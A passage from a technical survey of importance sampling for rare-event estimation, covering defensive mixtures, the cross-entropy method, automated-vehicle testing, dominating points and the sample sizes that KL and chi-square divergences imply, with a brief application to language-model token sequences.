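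Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, had already warned that the observed weights may give no sign of this fault, because the simulation may produce no samples from the neglected region. Yang and colleagues give a small discrete example in which the proposal concentrates on one side of the event. Most batches of samples contain nothing from the other side, and the chi-square divergence computed from them is far below its true value. Automatic methods for choosing the proposal can also miss part of the event. Owen gives an example with two independent normal coordinates, where the event is that the larger one exceeds 6. The search moved the proposal toward one of the two regions, and the estimate was about half of μ.

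### Two effects of undercoverage

Undercoverage inflates the variance, and it also makes the typical run wrong, but the two effects can differ greatly in size. Take a part of the event that accounts for a share s of μ, and let r₁ be the probability that the proposal lands in it. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to that part alone gives

V + 1 ≥ s²/r₁

If N is much smaller than 1/r₁, almost every run misses the part and gives an estimate that is too low by about the fraction s. When s is tiny, the typical error is tiny even if the variance is huge. In the example with a = 1, b = 2 and n = 16, s is 2 × 10⁻¹¹ and r₁ is about 2 × 10⁻³³. The relative variance is above 10¹¹, but missing the low side lowers the estimate by only two parts in a hundred billion. In the ±4 example s is one half, so the variance and the typical error are both large.

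*Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) addresses this difference. It argues that variance-based criteria are too strict when a proposal misses only minor parts of the event, and proposes a criterion based on the probability that the estimate is close to μ. One of its test problems is a random walk with ten dominating points, nine of them less significant than the first. This is a fair objection to treating the 1997 counterexamples as proof that every such estimate is wrong in practice. The objection helps only an analyst who has independent reason to think that s is small, since the samples contain no information about a part they never reach.

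### Defensive mixtures

An analyst who knows all the parts of the event can fix this by sampling from each of them. Glasserman and Wang gave an efficient alternative for each of their examples by putting explicit weight on the less likely paths. For the ±4 event, drawing half the samples from a normal distribution with mean 4 and half from one with mean −4 brings V back to 4.5.

The denominator of the weight must then be the density of the whole mixture. Dividing by the density of only the component that produced the sample also gives an unbiased estimate, but any sample that the upper component drew below −4 would get the same enormous weight as before, and V would return to about 10¹⁵. Elvira and Martino (2021), in *Advances in Importance Sampling*, report that dividing by the full mixture density never gives a higher variance than dividing by the single component's density, but that the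 single-component weighting is still common.

Hesterberg was concerned with pieces that the analyst does not know about. A simulation textbook of 1983 by Bratley, Fox and Schrage had concluded that "multidimensional importance sampling is risky" because nobody had a practical safeguard against a badly chosen proposal. Hesterberg's safeguard, which he first described in 1987, is to include the target itself in the mixture. In a *defensive mixture*, each sample comes from the target with probability α and from some other proposal q with probability 1 − α:

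q_α(x) = αp(x) + (1 − α)q(x)

Since the second term can't be negative, the weight satisfies

w(x) = p(x)/[αp(x) + (1 − α)q(x)] ≤ p(x)/[αp(x)] = 1/α

for every outcome x. The bound on the mean square follows directly:

Σ q_α(x) · w(x)² = Σ p(x) · w(x) ≤ (1/α) Σ p(x) = μ/α, all sums over x in A

The mixture's mean square is therefore at most 1/α times the naive one, however bad q may be. Because q_α is at least (1 − α)q, the mean square is also at most 1/(1 − α) times that of q alone. With α = 0.1, it is at most ten times that of naive Monte Carlo and at most 11% higher than that of q.

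Hesterberg measured the loss of efficiency on the event that a standard normal variable exceeds 2.326, which has probability 1%, using 2,000 experiments of 40 samples each. A normal proposal centred on the threshold reduced the mean squared error 36-fold relative to naive Monte Carlo. The reduction was 33-fold with α = 0.1 and 19-fold with α = 0.5. He generally used values of α between 0.1 and 0.5, and recommended the larger ones for harder problems.

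### What the cap does not give

A defensive mixture samples the neglected part of the event no more often than the target does. In the ±4 example, let α = 0.1 and let the other component be the normal distribution with mean 4. A sample in the lower tail then has weight 10 instead of tens of billions, and V falls from 10¹⁵ to about 79,000. This is five times the value for naive Monte Carlo, because nine tenths of the samples have almost no chance of landing in that tail. An accuracy of 10% would take 7.9 million samples, against 1.6 million for naive Monte Carlo.

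In a short run of 1,000 samples, about 100 come from the target, and the chance that any of them lands below −4 is 0.3%. So 99.7% of runs again return about half of μ, with a standard error of about 7%. In the remaining 0.3%, a single sample below −4 adds 0.01 to the estimate, about 160 times μ.

More generally, if the proposal misses a part of the event that has probability m under the target, N samples from the mixture all miss it with probability about e^(−αmN). With α = 0.1 and 1,000 samples, the analyst can rule out, with 95% confidence, only missed parts with probability above 3%, which is of little use when the event has a probability of one in a million.

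The cap is more useful for guarantees that hold for a finite number of samples, since many of them require a known upper limit on the weights. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses a defensive mixture to certify, with such a guarantee, that a system starting from a given set of states rarely fails.

Most of the efficiency gain has to come from the other components, as Hesterberg's own application shows. A large electric utility wanted to know how much oil to store for the winter, when a shortage had a probability of about 0.003. In a simplified three-month model, a shortage could come from one bad month or any combination of bad months, which gives seven possibilities. An equal mixture of the target and a single tilted distribution was 12 times as efficient as naive Monte Carlo for estimating the shortage probability. When Hesterberg replaced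 the single tilt with seven, one for each possibility, the mixture became 55 times as efficient as naive Monte Carlo. Of 500 samples, 250 came from the target, 117 from the tilt toward a bad December and January, and only one from the tilt toward a bad February alone.

Mixing can also waste a very good proposal. The exponential distribution starting at 4 has a relative variance of 0.010 for the upper tail alone, and giving a tenth of the samples to the target raises this to about 0.12. The absolute loss is small, but the ratio has no upper limit, because V for the original proposal could be zero. Owen and Zhou (2000), in *Safe and Effective Importance Sampling*, removed this loss with control variates, which are quantities with a known mean that the analyst uses to correct the estimate. Under the mixture, the ratio q(x)/q_α(x) has mean 1. For any number β, the average of

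[p(x)I(x) − βq(x)]/q_α(x) + β

is therefore still an unbiased estimate of μ. Setting β = μ makes the variance of one term

Σ [p(x)I(x) − μq(x)]²/q_α(x) ≤ [1/(1 − α)] · Σ [p(x)I(x) − μq(x)]²/q(x), over all x

The last sum is the variance of one weighted sample from q alone, provided that q covers the whole event. The same argument with p in place of q gives the naive variance divided by α. In practice μ is unknown, so the analyst estimates the coefficients by regression, which adds a negligible bias when N is large. He and Owen (2014), in *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling*, state the theorem for any number of components. With the best coefficients, the variance is no higher than if the analyst had kept only the samples from the best component, and the analyst doesn't need to know which component that is. In the exponential example V is then at most 0.011.

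The guarantee is relative to the mixture's components. If these are the target and the normal distribution with mean 4, the target is the better one for the ±4 event, so the theorem guarantees only that the variance is at most 1/α times the naive variance. Adding the normal distribution with mean −4 solves the problem. With 10% of the samples from the target and 45% from each shifted distribution, V is about 5.1 even without control variates.

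Another safeguard prevents the proposal's tails from being too thin. A normal proposal that matches the mean and variance of the target's draws above 4 has a standard deviation of only 0.22. Its density falls off so much faster than the target's at large x that the estimate has infinite variance, even though the proposal looks well suited to the upper tail. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) prevents this by constraining the covariance of every component in a learned mixture. All the components can then move toward the event, with none reserved for the target.

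### Mixing along a sequence

When the outcome is a sequence, such as a text of L tokens, the analyst can mix the target and the proposal in two ways. This choice applies to any proposal that is a language model, including the steered models that Angell, Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2026) use in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. One way is to choose between the target and the proposal once, before the first token, and generate the whole output with the chosen model. The probability of an output y is then αp(y) + (1 − α)q(y), so the weight is at most 1/α however long the output is.

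The other way is to mix the two models' next-token distributions at every step. Each token's ratio is then at most 1/α, but the weight of the output is the product of L such ratios:

w(y) = ∏ p(yₗ | earlier tokens)/[αp(yₗ | earlier tokens) + (1 − α)q(yₗ | earlier tokens)] ≤ α^(−L)

With α = 0.1 and L = 50 tokens, the cap is 10⁵⁰, because the target supplies every token with probability only α^L. An output reaches the cap if the proposal gives zero probability to each of its tokens. If the proposal gives zero probability to only three tokens and agrees with the target on the rest, the weight is already 1,000. A larger α helps only when nearly every token comes from the target. For 100 tokens, α = 0.99 gives a cap of 2.7, but then an average of only one token per output comes from the proposal, which may be too few to make the event much more common.

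## Proposals found by search in engineering simulation (1997 to 2021)

Exponential tilts and mixtures of them work when an analyst can calculate where the event's most likely points lie. Engineers testing a telephone network or a self-driving car usually have no formula for the event, only a simulator that turns a set of conditions into an outcome. They have to run the simulator to learn which conditions lead to failure.

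Starting in 1997, the operations researcher Reuven Rubinstein used a computer search to choose the proposal. The search draws samples, keeps those closest to failure, and moves the proposal toward them. This made importance sampling usable on systems that nobody could analyse. But there is no longer a proof that the proposal covers the whole event, because the search is guided only by outcomes it has already produced.

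### The cross-entropy method

If an event has a probability of one in a million, a first batch of 1,000 samples from the target almost never contains a hit, so a search has nothing to learn from. Rubinstein's solution was to begin with an easier event. Each outcome gets a score, such as the length of a queue, and the event is a score of at least γ. De Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005), in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*, give the procedure:

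1. Draw N samples from the current proposal, which in the first round is the target.
2. Set a temporary threshold at the score that only the top fraction ρ of the samples reach, with ρ typically between 1% and 10%. If this threshold is above γ, use γ.
3. Count the samples that reach the threshold as hits, weight each one by p/q, and use them to choose the parameters of the next proposal.
4. Repeat until the threshold reaches γ. Then draw a larger batch from the final proposal and compute the usual importance-sampling estimate.

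For many common families, including exponential distributions and normal distributions with a fixed variance, step 3 is a weighted average:

new mean = Σ w(xᵢ) xᵢ / Σ w(xᵢ), both sums over the hits

The average must be weighted to estimate the mean of the temporary event under the target, because the unweighted samples reflect the current proposal.

The tutorial's example is a network of five roads with random, exponentially distributed lengths. The event is that the shortest route from one end to the other is at least 2 long. With 1,000 samples per round and ρ = 10%, the threshold rose from 0.58 to 1.03, 1.50, 1.92 and finally 2. The search multiplied the mean length of the first road by almost seven and left that of the third nearly unchanged, so it identified which roads mattered. A final batch of 100,000 samples gave a probability estimate of 1.34 × 10⁻⁵ with a relative error of 3%. Naive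 Monte Carlo needed 100 million samples for the same accuracy and took 6,350 seconds instead of 3.

### Why KL divergence stands in for variance

Rubinstein's 1997 version looked for the parameters with the smallest variance. Two years later he switched to the KL divergence from the ideal proposal, which the tutorial also calls cross-entropy. For a proposal q with parameters θ,

KL(p(·|A) ‖ q) = Σ p(x|A) log p(x|A) − Σ p(x|A) log q(x)

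The first sum does not depend on θ, so minimising the divergence means maximising the second. Since p(x|A) = p(x)/μ, the unknown μ only rescales that sum and does not affect the choice of θ. The best θ therefore maximises the average of log q(x) over the hits, with each hit weighted by p/q for the proposal that produced it. This is maximum-likelihood fitting with weighted data, which often has an explicit solution. Minimising the variance means minimising Σ p(x)²/q(x) over the event, which does not require μ either but generally takes a numerical optimisation in every round.

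The KL and variance criteria often agree closely. For a standard normal variable above 4, the KL criterion sets the proposal's mean to 4.23, the variable's average value when it exceeds 4. A mean of 4.12 minimizes the variance, but the relative variance V is only slightly lower there, at 4.47 compared with 4.50 for the KL choice. In 2002 Homem-de-Mello and Rubinstein reported that the two choices tend to coincide as the event becomes rarer.

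The proposal that minimises KL divergence and the one that minimises variance can differ greatly when no member of the family resembles the ideal proposal. Neglecting part of the event increases the KL divergence far less than the variance, as the very lopsided proposal in the example with four outcomes showed.

### How the fit can collapse

A small batch of hits can also push the search away from the minimum of its own criterion. One example is the event that a standard normal variable lies above 4 or below −4, with distance from zero as the score and the normal distributions with variance 1 as the family. The two tails balance, so the KL criterion is smallest at a mean of 0, where the proposal is the target itself. No shift of the mean gives a lower variance than naive Monte Carlo.

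With 1,000 samples per round and ρ = 1%, the first round has ten hits. There is a 34% chance that they split seven to three or more unevenly between the two sides. If seven are on the upper side, the new mean is about 1.16. In the next round the ten highest scores are above roughly 3.5, and the shifted proposal produces a sample below −3.5 only about twice in a million draws, so all ten hits are almost certainly positive. The mean moves to about 3.7 and then to 4.2, and the search ends with a proposal for the upper tail alone. Its estimate is half of μ, and the weights can't correct this because they apply only to samples that were drawn.

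Adjusting the variance as well would have helped. The best fit is then a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 4.2, which covers both tails and gives a V of about 17.

Parameters can also get stuck. Suppose the outcome is a series of coin tosses with adjustable odds, and none of the hits in one round has heads on the fifth coin. The update sets that coin's chance of heads to zero, and no later round can raise it. If the event can occur with heads on that coin, the support condition fails. De Boer and colleagues describe this problem in the optimisation version of the method. They fix it by moving each parameter only part of the way to its new value in each round, usually 40% to 90% of the way.

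Fitting too many parameters can make the estimate unreliable even when the rare event is a single region. Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn (2013), in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, considered 80 coins that each land heads with probability 0.1, and the event that at least 48 of them show heads. The best proposal in the family gives every coin a 0.6 chance of heads. The search used five rounds of 10,000 samples with ρ = 1%, so each round fitted 80 parameters to about 100 selected samples. The final estimate from 50,000 samples was typically 3 × 10⁻²⁸, with an estimated relative error of 30%. The true probability is 8.1 × 10⁻²⁸, which is more than five estimated standard errors higher.

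Kroese and colleagues got much better parameters by drawing 10,000 samples approximately from the ideal proposal, using a Markov chain that redraws one coin at a time given the others. The method doesn't require knowing μ, but the analyst must be able to evaluate the score directly. The estimate became 7.96 × 10⁻²⁸ with a relative error of 1%. A tenfold larger batch per round also improved the ordinary search considerably, but the search became less reliable as the number of coins grew.

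### Testing automated vehicles

Serious crashes are so rare that test drives on public roads provide little evidence about them. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, calculated that an average American driver would need 6,877 years to experience a fatal crash. They simulated a single manoeuvre, in which a human driver cuts in front of an automated car. Instrumented cars had recorded 403,581 lane changes around Ann Arbor, Michigan, and the target distribution came from the 173,692 in which the gap between the two cars was closing. The team described each of these by the speed of the car cutting in, the distance between the cars, and the time to collision. Members of the same group had tuned the proposal by hand in an earlier study. In this one, they used the cross-entropy method to tilt the distributions of distance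 and time to collision, with separate parameters for low, medium and high speeds.

Zhao and colleagues needed 364 simulations with importance sampling to estimate how often the cars came dangerously close (a conflict), about 16 times fewer than the 5,900 needed with naive Monte Carlo. Both runs stopped when the 80% confidence interval was within 20% of the estimate, and they converged to the same rate. The headline speedups are far larger, from about 2,800 for conflicts to 18,600 for injuries, because they compare miles driven. A naturalistic test covers 7.64 miles per relevant lane change, and the simulation skips the miles in between, which accounts for a factor of about 170 for conflicts.

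Conditions in this study were favourable because the search adjusted only two parameters at a time, there was one main failure mode, and conflicts were common enough to check the estimate with naive Monte Carlo.

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) tested a complete driving system, including its perception, among five other vehicles on a simulated stretch of the I-80 highway in California. About 500 numbers described each simulation. Of these, 404 were weights of a neural network that imitated human drivers, and the rest set the starting positions, angles and speeds. The rare event was a time to collision below a threshold.

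Because the importance weights became numerically unstable in so many dimensions, O'Kelly and colleagues restricted the search. They let the mean of each network weight move by at most 0.01 and kept the distributions of the starting conditions within a fixed range of shapes. The resulting proposals produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as naive Monte Carlo. This gain is modest compared with classical tilting, which can raise the hit rate by a factor of thousands.

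For a driving system that did not use cameras, they could check the estimates against 1.3 million naive simulations.

| Time-to-collision threshold | Naive, 1.3 million samples | Cross-entropy, 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | (1.24 ± 0.31) × 10⁻⁵ | (1.98 ± 0.89) × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.15 | (8.06 ± 0.79) × 10⁻⁵ | (6.61 ± 1.50) × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.19 | (1.33 ± 0.03) × 10⁻³ | (1.08 ± 0.10) × 10⁻³ |
| 0.20 | (1.86 ± 0.04) × 10⁻³ | (1.64 ± 0.14) × 10⁻³ |

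The cross-entropy estimate is below the reference at three of the four thresholds, and at the 0.19 threshold it is 2.5 standard errors below. The rows share samples, so this is only weak evidence of undercoverage. The table leaves out the 100 rounds of 5,000 simulations used for the search. Naive Monte Carlo with the full 600,000 simulations would have had a smaller standard error at all four thresholds.

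For the camera-based system, the search took only 20,000 simulations. With 50,000 samples for each method, the cross-entropy estimates were 33% to 56% lower than the naive ones at all four thresholds, and most had smaller standard errors. O'Kelly and colleagues considered the cross-entropy estimates better calibrated. But the proposal may have missed some kinds of accident, which would also lower the estimates and shrink their apparent errors. A much larger naive run would be needed to determine which explanation is right.

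The paper's description of the proposal gives some reason for concern, because the proposal's starting conditions varied only half as much as the target's. The target used a Beta(2, 2) distribution for them, and the search could choose shape parameters up to 7 for the proposal. If a shape parameter is 4 or more and accidents are still possible at the corresponding edge of the range, V is infinite.

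### Missed dominating points

Ding Zhao and Henry Lam later worked with Mansur Arief and others on this weakness. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, built on the dominating points that Sadowsky had described. For a standard normal target, the flat boundary through a point a is perpendicular to the line from the origin to a. When no single boundary has the whole event beyond it, several can cover the event between them. A *dominating set* is a smallest collection of points in the event for which every outcome of the event lies on or beyond at least one of the boundaries:

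a · (x − a) ≥ 0 for at least one a in the set

Each point in the set is the most likely outcome in its own part of the event. The event beyond ±4 has two such points, at 4 and −4.

The definition matters because it limits the weights. Under a normal proposal centred at a, an outcome x has weight e^(−a·x + |a|²/2), which equals e^(−|a|²/2) · e^(−a·(x − a)). Beyond the boundary the last factor is at most 1. If the proposal is an equal mixture of m normal distributions, one at each dominating point, then no outcome in the event has a weight above m · e^(−|a*|²/2), where a* is the dominating point closest to the origin. Since V = W/μ − 1, where W is the average weight of event outcomes under the target,

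V + 1 ≤ m · e^(−|a*|²/2)/μ

For the event beyond ±4 this bound is 10.6, and the exact value of V + 1 is 5.5. Arief and colleagues proved that such mixtures are logarithmically efficient under mild conditions on the event's shape.

If the mixture leaves out a dominating point, the bound no longer applies. Arief and colleagues studied the probability that a normal variable lies above γ or below −kγ, with k between 0 and 3, using a proposal centred at γ. As γ rises, the true relative variance grows exponentially, much as in Glasserman and Wang's counterexamples. Arief and colleagues also proved that if the number of samples grows only polynomially in γ, the estimate settles near the probability of the upper part alone. With overwhelming probability, the relative variance calculated from those samples also grows at most polynomially, so it looks like that of an efficient estimator.

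They then showed that an automatic search produces this error in practice. Their test problem had two random inputs and an event with two dominating points, with probabilities as low as about 10⁻²⁴. A cross-entropy search over single normal distributions found only one of the two points. Its estimates were consistently about 50% too low, but its reported relative error was below 5% for nearly all settings. A search over mixtures of two normal distributions gave accurate estimates. An analyst can therefore avoid the problem by choosing the right number of components, but has to know in advance how many ways the system can fail.

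### An upper bound instead of an estimate

Arief and colleagues responded by changing the goal. The usual requirement limits the chance that the estimate is wrong by more than a fraction ε of μ in either direction. Their *relaxed efficiency certificate* limits only the chance that the estimate is too low:

probability that μ̂ < (1 − ε)μ is at most δ

The number of samples may grow only as a power of log(1/μ). For a safety test, an overestimate is a much smaller problem than an underestimate.

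Deep-PrAE assumes orthogonal monotonicity, meaning that all the inputs that matter are positive numbers, such as the severity of each braking manoeuvre, and that increasing any of them never turns a failure into a safe outcome. If one sample is safe, every combination with equal or smaller values must be safe too. Together, the safe samples mark out a region that can't contain any failures.

The method collects samples from any search, even a poor one. It trains a neural network to separate failures from safe outcomes, then moves the network's cut-off until every point classified as safe lies inside the proven region. All other points count as failures, so the learned event contains the whole true event. An optimiser finds the learned event's dominating points one at a time, and a mixture centred on all of them is used to estimate the event's probability. The expected value of this estimate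 is at least μ.

In the problem with two inputs, Deep-PrAE started from the samples of the failed single-normal search and still produced a valid upper bound. A companion lower bound, built the same way from the failures, showed how far off the upper bound could be. The network matters because the proven region has a jagged boundary, and each corner adds a dominating point. Without the network, the upper bound was up to a hundred times higher. In a car-following simulation with 15 random inputs, the version without the network had 5,644 dominating points at one setting, against 42 with it. Naive Monte Carlo produced no hits there in 10,000 samples, so the methods could only be checked against each other.

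The upper bound can be much too high if few samples fall near the boundary between safe and unsafe outcomes. For the version without the network, Arief and colleagues proved a limit on the size of the wrongly included region that shrinks roughly like n^(−1/d), for n samples and d inputs. With 15 inputs, halving that limit takes about 33,000 times as many samples. The guarantee also requires monotonicity. If a failure lies between the origin and a safe sample, the method declares it safe, and the computed upper bound can fall below μ. Many systems don't meet this condition, and text has no obvious ordering that would satisfy it. Arief and colleagues suggested training a mapping to a space where the condition holds.

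In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021), Arief, Bai and colleagues extended the theory of dominating points from normal inputs to other light-tailed distributions. They warned that standard diagnostic checks can fail to show the error in the estimate.

Searches still have difficulty with events made up of several regions. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes that cross-entropy estimates become more unstable in such cases, even though the method often fits mixtures. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) reports that finding all the important regions becomes harder when they are disconnected. In *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*, Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026) use niching techniques from evolutionary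 optimisation, which keep a population of candidate solutions spread over several optima. Their method consistently avoided the degenerate behaviour of existing methods on several test problems of this type.

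## How many samples a mismatch costs (2003 to 2018)

O'Kelly and colleagues kept their search close to the target because the weights became unstable with about 500 random inputs. Structural engineers and weather forecasters had encountered the same instability years earlier. It raises the general question of how many samples importance sampling needs for a given target and proposal. The relative variance V gives one answer, but this can be far more than the number that makes a typical run accurate, for example when the proposal neglects a tiny part of the event.

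### Weight collapse in high dimension

Au and Beck (2002), in *Importance Sampling in High Dimensions*, studied structures with many uncertain parameters, all standard normal. They found that a proposal centred on the design points (the most likely points of failure) still works as long as its covariance stays close to the target's. Proposals built around random pre-samples (points from an earlier simulation) generally do not work.

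A calculation with 1,000 independent coordinates shows why. The event is that the first coordinate exceeds 4, and the proposal shifts that coordinate's mean to 4. The weight depends only on the first coordinate, so V is 4.5, as in one dimension. If the proposal's standard deviation is also 10% too large in each of the other 999 coordinates, each of them multiplies V + 1 by 1.21/√1.42, or about 1.015, and V rises to about 24 million. Centring the proposal on a pre-sample, which is a random point in the event, increases V even more. The point's 999 irrelevant coordinates take ordinary random values, which together put it about 32 standard deviations from the target's centre, so the proposal is shifted far in directions that don't affect whether the event occurs.

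Weather forecasters encountered this problem in *particle filters*. These track the state of a system, such as the atmosphere, using many simulated guesses called particles. When new observations arrive, the filter weights each particle by how well it predicted them. This is importance sampling, with the forecast as the proposal and the forecast updated by the observations as the target. The filter can compute the weights only up to an unknown constant, so it divides each one by their sum.

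Bengtsson, Bickel and Li (2008), in *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited*, proved that the largest of these normalised weights tends to 1 as the number of dimensions d grows, if log N grows more slowly than the cube root of d. A single particle then determines the whole update. In their simulations, each component of the state was standard normal and was observed with standard normal noise. They increased the number of particles from 316 at d = 10 to about 17,700 at d = 50 and 100,000 at d = 100, but the largest weight still moved toward 1. Heavy-tailed observation noise slowed the collapse but did not prevent it. For the same kind of system with 200 components, *Obstacles to high-dimensional particle filtering* (2008) gives the requirement as at least 10¹¹ particles.

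*Sharp failure rates for the bootstrap particle filter in high dimensions* (Bickel, Li and Bengtsson, 2008) proved that for normal distributions N has to grow exponentially with an *effective dimension*, rather than with the raw number of dimensions. The effective dimension is the sum of the components' forecast variances, measured in units of the observation noise. For example, if the j-th component has variance 1/j, a million components have an effective dimension of only about 14. If the sum stays finite as components are added, the weights do not collapse.

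### The exponential of the KL divergence

The effective dimension applies to only one kind of system, but *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) gives a rule for any target and proposal. Chatterjee and Diaconis became interested in the problem through a question from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had used importance sampling to count the paths across a 10 × 10 grid that never visit a point twice. His running estimates fluctuated wildly, but an exact count later showed that his answer, about 1.6 × 10²⁴, was surprisingly accurate.

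Their rule is that the required number of samples is roughly e^L, where L = KL(p ‖ q) is the average of log w under the target. The theorem has two halves. In both, P is a probability under the target, f is the function whose average the analyst wants, and t ≥ 0 sets how far N is from e^L. If N = e^(L+t), then

average absolute error ≤ ‖f‖ · [e^(−t/4) + 2√P(log w > L + t/2)]

where ‖f‖ is the root mean square of f under the target. If N = e^(L−t), the method fails even for the constant function f = 1, whose average is obviously 1. The estimate is then just the average weight of the samples, and for any δ between 0 and 1

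probability that the average weight is at least 1 − δ ≤ e^(−t/2) + P(log w ≤ L − t/2)/(1 − δ)

The second half follows from Markov's inequality. The average of w under the proposal is 1, so a sample has a weight above a with probability at most 1/a. With a = e^(L−t/2), the chance that any of the e^(L−t) samples has a weight above a is at most e^(−t/2), so nearly every run has no weight above a. If most of the target's probability lies on outcomes with larger weights, such a run misses most of the target, and its average weight is far below 1.

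For the first half, Chatterjee and Diaconis set f to zero wherever the weight exceeds a = e^(L+t/2). This loses little if the target rarely produces such weights. The remaining weights are at most a, so the standard error of the truncated estimate is at most ‖f‖ · √(a/N) = ‖f‖ · e^(−t/4).

Both halves need the typical deviation of log w from its average L under the target to be small compared with L. The required sample size then has a cut-off on a logarithmic scale. For example, if the target is 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time and the proposal is a fair coin, L is 8.2 and e^L is about 3,700. The standard deviation of log w is 3.9, so the transition from failure to success extends over a factor of roughly 50 on either side of e^L. With 10,000 tosses, L is 823 and the standard deviation is 39, so the uncertainty in the exponent is less than 5%.

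The theorem gives the cut-off but is a poor guide to accuracy. Reducing the term e^(−t/4) to 5% takes a t of about 12, or 160,000 times e^L samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis write that they did not try to find the best error bounds. Their second theorem extends the result to normalised weights, so it also covers particle filters. In the simulations by Bengtsson and colleagues, the average KL divergence is ½ log 2 per component, so e^L is about 2^(d/2). That is 32 particles for 10 components, 34 million for 50, and 10¹⁵ for 100, and only the run with 10 components had enough.

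### When chi-square gives a different count

For the coin example, the chi-square count is 1 + χ² = 1.16¹⁰⁰, or about 2.8 million, compared with a KL count of 3,700. More than half of the 2.8 million comes from sequences with 84 or more heads, which the target produces only about once in a thousand sequences. An estimate that misses them is typically only 0.1% too low. They add so much to the variance because the rare simulation that contains one has an enormous error. The KL count therefore describes the error in a typical simulation, while the chi-square count describes the mean squared error over all simulations.

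The chi-square count comes with a more useful guarantee. Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, give the following bound for normalised weights and any f between −1 and 1:

mean squared error ≤ 4(1 + χ²(p ‖ q))/N

A sample much larger than 1 + χ² is therefore always enough. They also prove that a much smaller sample fails for some such f if the variance of w under the target is less than (1 + χ²)². One of their examples meets this condition with only five measurements of five unknown quantities. In that example, 1 + χ² grows like γ⁻⁵ as the noise level γ shrinks, so measurements ten times as precise require about 100,000 times as many samples. In their simulations, collapse was frequent when N grew like γ⁻⁴ and much less frequent when N grew like γ⁻⁶.

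Sanz-Alonso and Wang note that the condition may fail in high dimension. It always fails with many independent coordinates of the same kind, because 1 + Var(w)/(1 + χ²)² is a product over the coordinates and so grows with their number. The KL count then becomes the cut-off for a typical run.

Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, derived both counts from one argument. The most uneven set of N normalised weights puts all the weight on one sample. Its KL divergence from equal weights is log N, and its chi-square divergence is N − 1. If the target's divergence from the proposal is larger than that, N samples cannot reproduce it. With fewer than about e^L samples, there is at least an even chance that either the total weight or the estimated average of log w is wrong by more than a set tolerance. With fewer than about χ² samples, the same is true of the total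 weight or the estimated average of w. The chi-square count is larger because the average of w depends on extreme weights, which makes it harder to estimate. If χ² is infinite and the KL divergence is finite, only the KL count is informative.

Estimating χ² by simulation is itself unreliable. Sanz-Alonso illustrated the bounds with a standard normal proposal and a target shifted by m, and estimated χ² from 10⁸ samples. At m = 3.5 this estimate gave a required sample size of about 10⁴, but the exact value, 1 + χ² = e^(m²), gives about 170,000. The estimate was too low because the average that defines χ² depends mainly on outcomes near 7, and a standard normal variable exceeds 7 only about once in 10¹² draws.

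### A single rare event

For a rare event, the error has to be small relative to μ. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the relevant divergence is then the one between the ideal proposal and the actual one:

L_A = KL(p(·|A) ‖ q), and the required N is roughly e^(L_A)

Separating the hit rate r from the mismatch inside the event, as in the formula for the variance, gives

e^(L_A) = (1/r) · e^(KL(p(·|A) ‖ q(·|A)))

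With naive Monte Carlo, r = μ and there is no mismatch inside the event, so the count is 1/μ. That many samples produce one hit on average, but 10% accuracy needs a hundred hits.

For a standard normal variable above 4 and a normal proposal with mean θ, the divergence is

L_A = θ²/2 − 4.23θ + log(1/μ)

where 4.23 is the variable's average value when it exceeds 4. Shifts of 2, 4, 6 and 8 then cost about 50, 4, 20 and 5,000 samples, compared with 31,600 for no shift. The corresponding values of V + 1 are 54, 5.5, 33 and 11,000. The two measures stay within about a factor of two because nearly all of the event lies between 4 and 5, so log w varies little.

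For θ = 4, KL(p ‖ q) is 8, so estimating averages over the whole target would take about 3,000 samples, whereas 4 are enough to reach the cut-off for the event. The gain is larger in a coin example, where the event is at least 90 heads in 100 fair tosses and has probability 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. With a proposal that lands heads 90% of the time, e^(L_A) is about 5. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this choice of coin gives the smallest sample count when the number of tosses is large, which agrees with Siegmund's result for the variance.

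The KL count can also be far too small. For the event beyond ±4 and a normal proposal with mean 4, e^(L_A) is about 47 million, yet a run of 47 million samples will almost certainly contain nothing below −4, so the estimate will be about half of μ. This does not contradict the theorem, because its condition fails. Under the ideal proposal, the log-weight (after dividing the weight by μ) is about 0.8 in the upper tail and 34.6 in the lower, each with probability one half, so its average of 17.7 is far from both values. It takes one or two samples to reach the upper tail and about 10¹⁵ to reach the lower. The chi-square count, 1.1 × 10¹⁵, is the right one here.

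The proof of the first half works for any limit a on the weights, which explains both kinds of disagreement. With f = 1, the error is at most √(a/N) + 2√P(w > a). This bound is small when only a small share of the target has weights above a and N is large compared with a. Missing the extreme weights does little harm in the coin example with 70% heads, where they belong to a thousandth of the target, but it matters in the example with two tails, where they belong to half of the event. The analyst seldom knows these shares in advance, so a large gap between the two counts is a reason to find out which outcomes cause it.

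### Growth with sequence length

A text of 200 tokens is a high-dimensional outcome, so small mismatches add up along it. If the tokens were independent, their KL divergences would add and their factors 1 + χ² would multiply. Sanz-Alonso and Wang use this product rule for independent coordinates in their analysis of high dimension. For a rare event, the mismatch at each token is measured between the proposal and the ideal proposal, so it already includes the hit rate.

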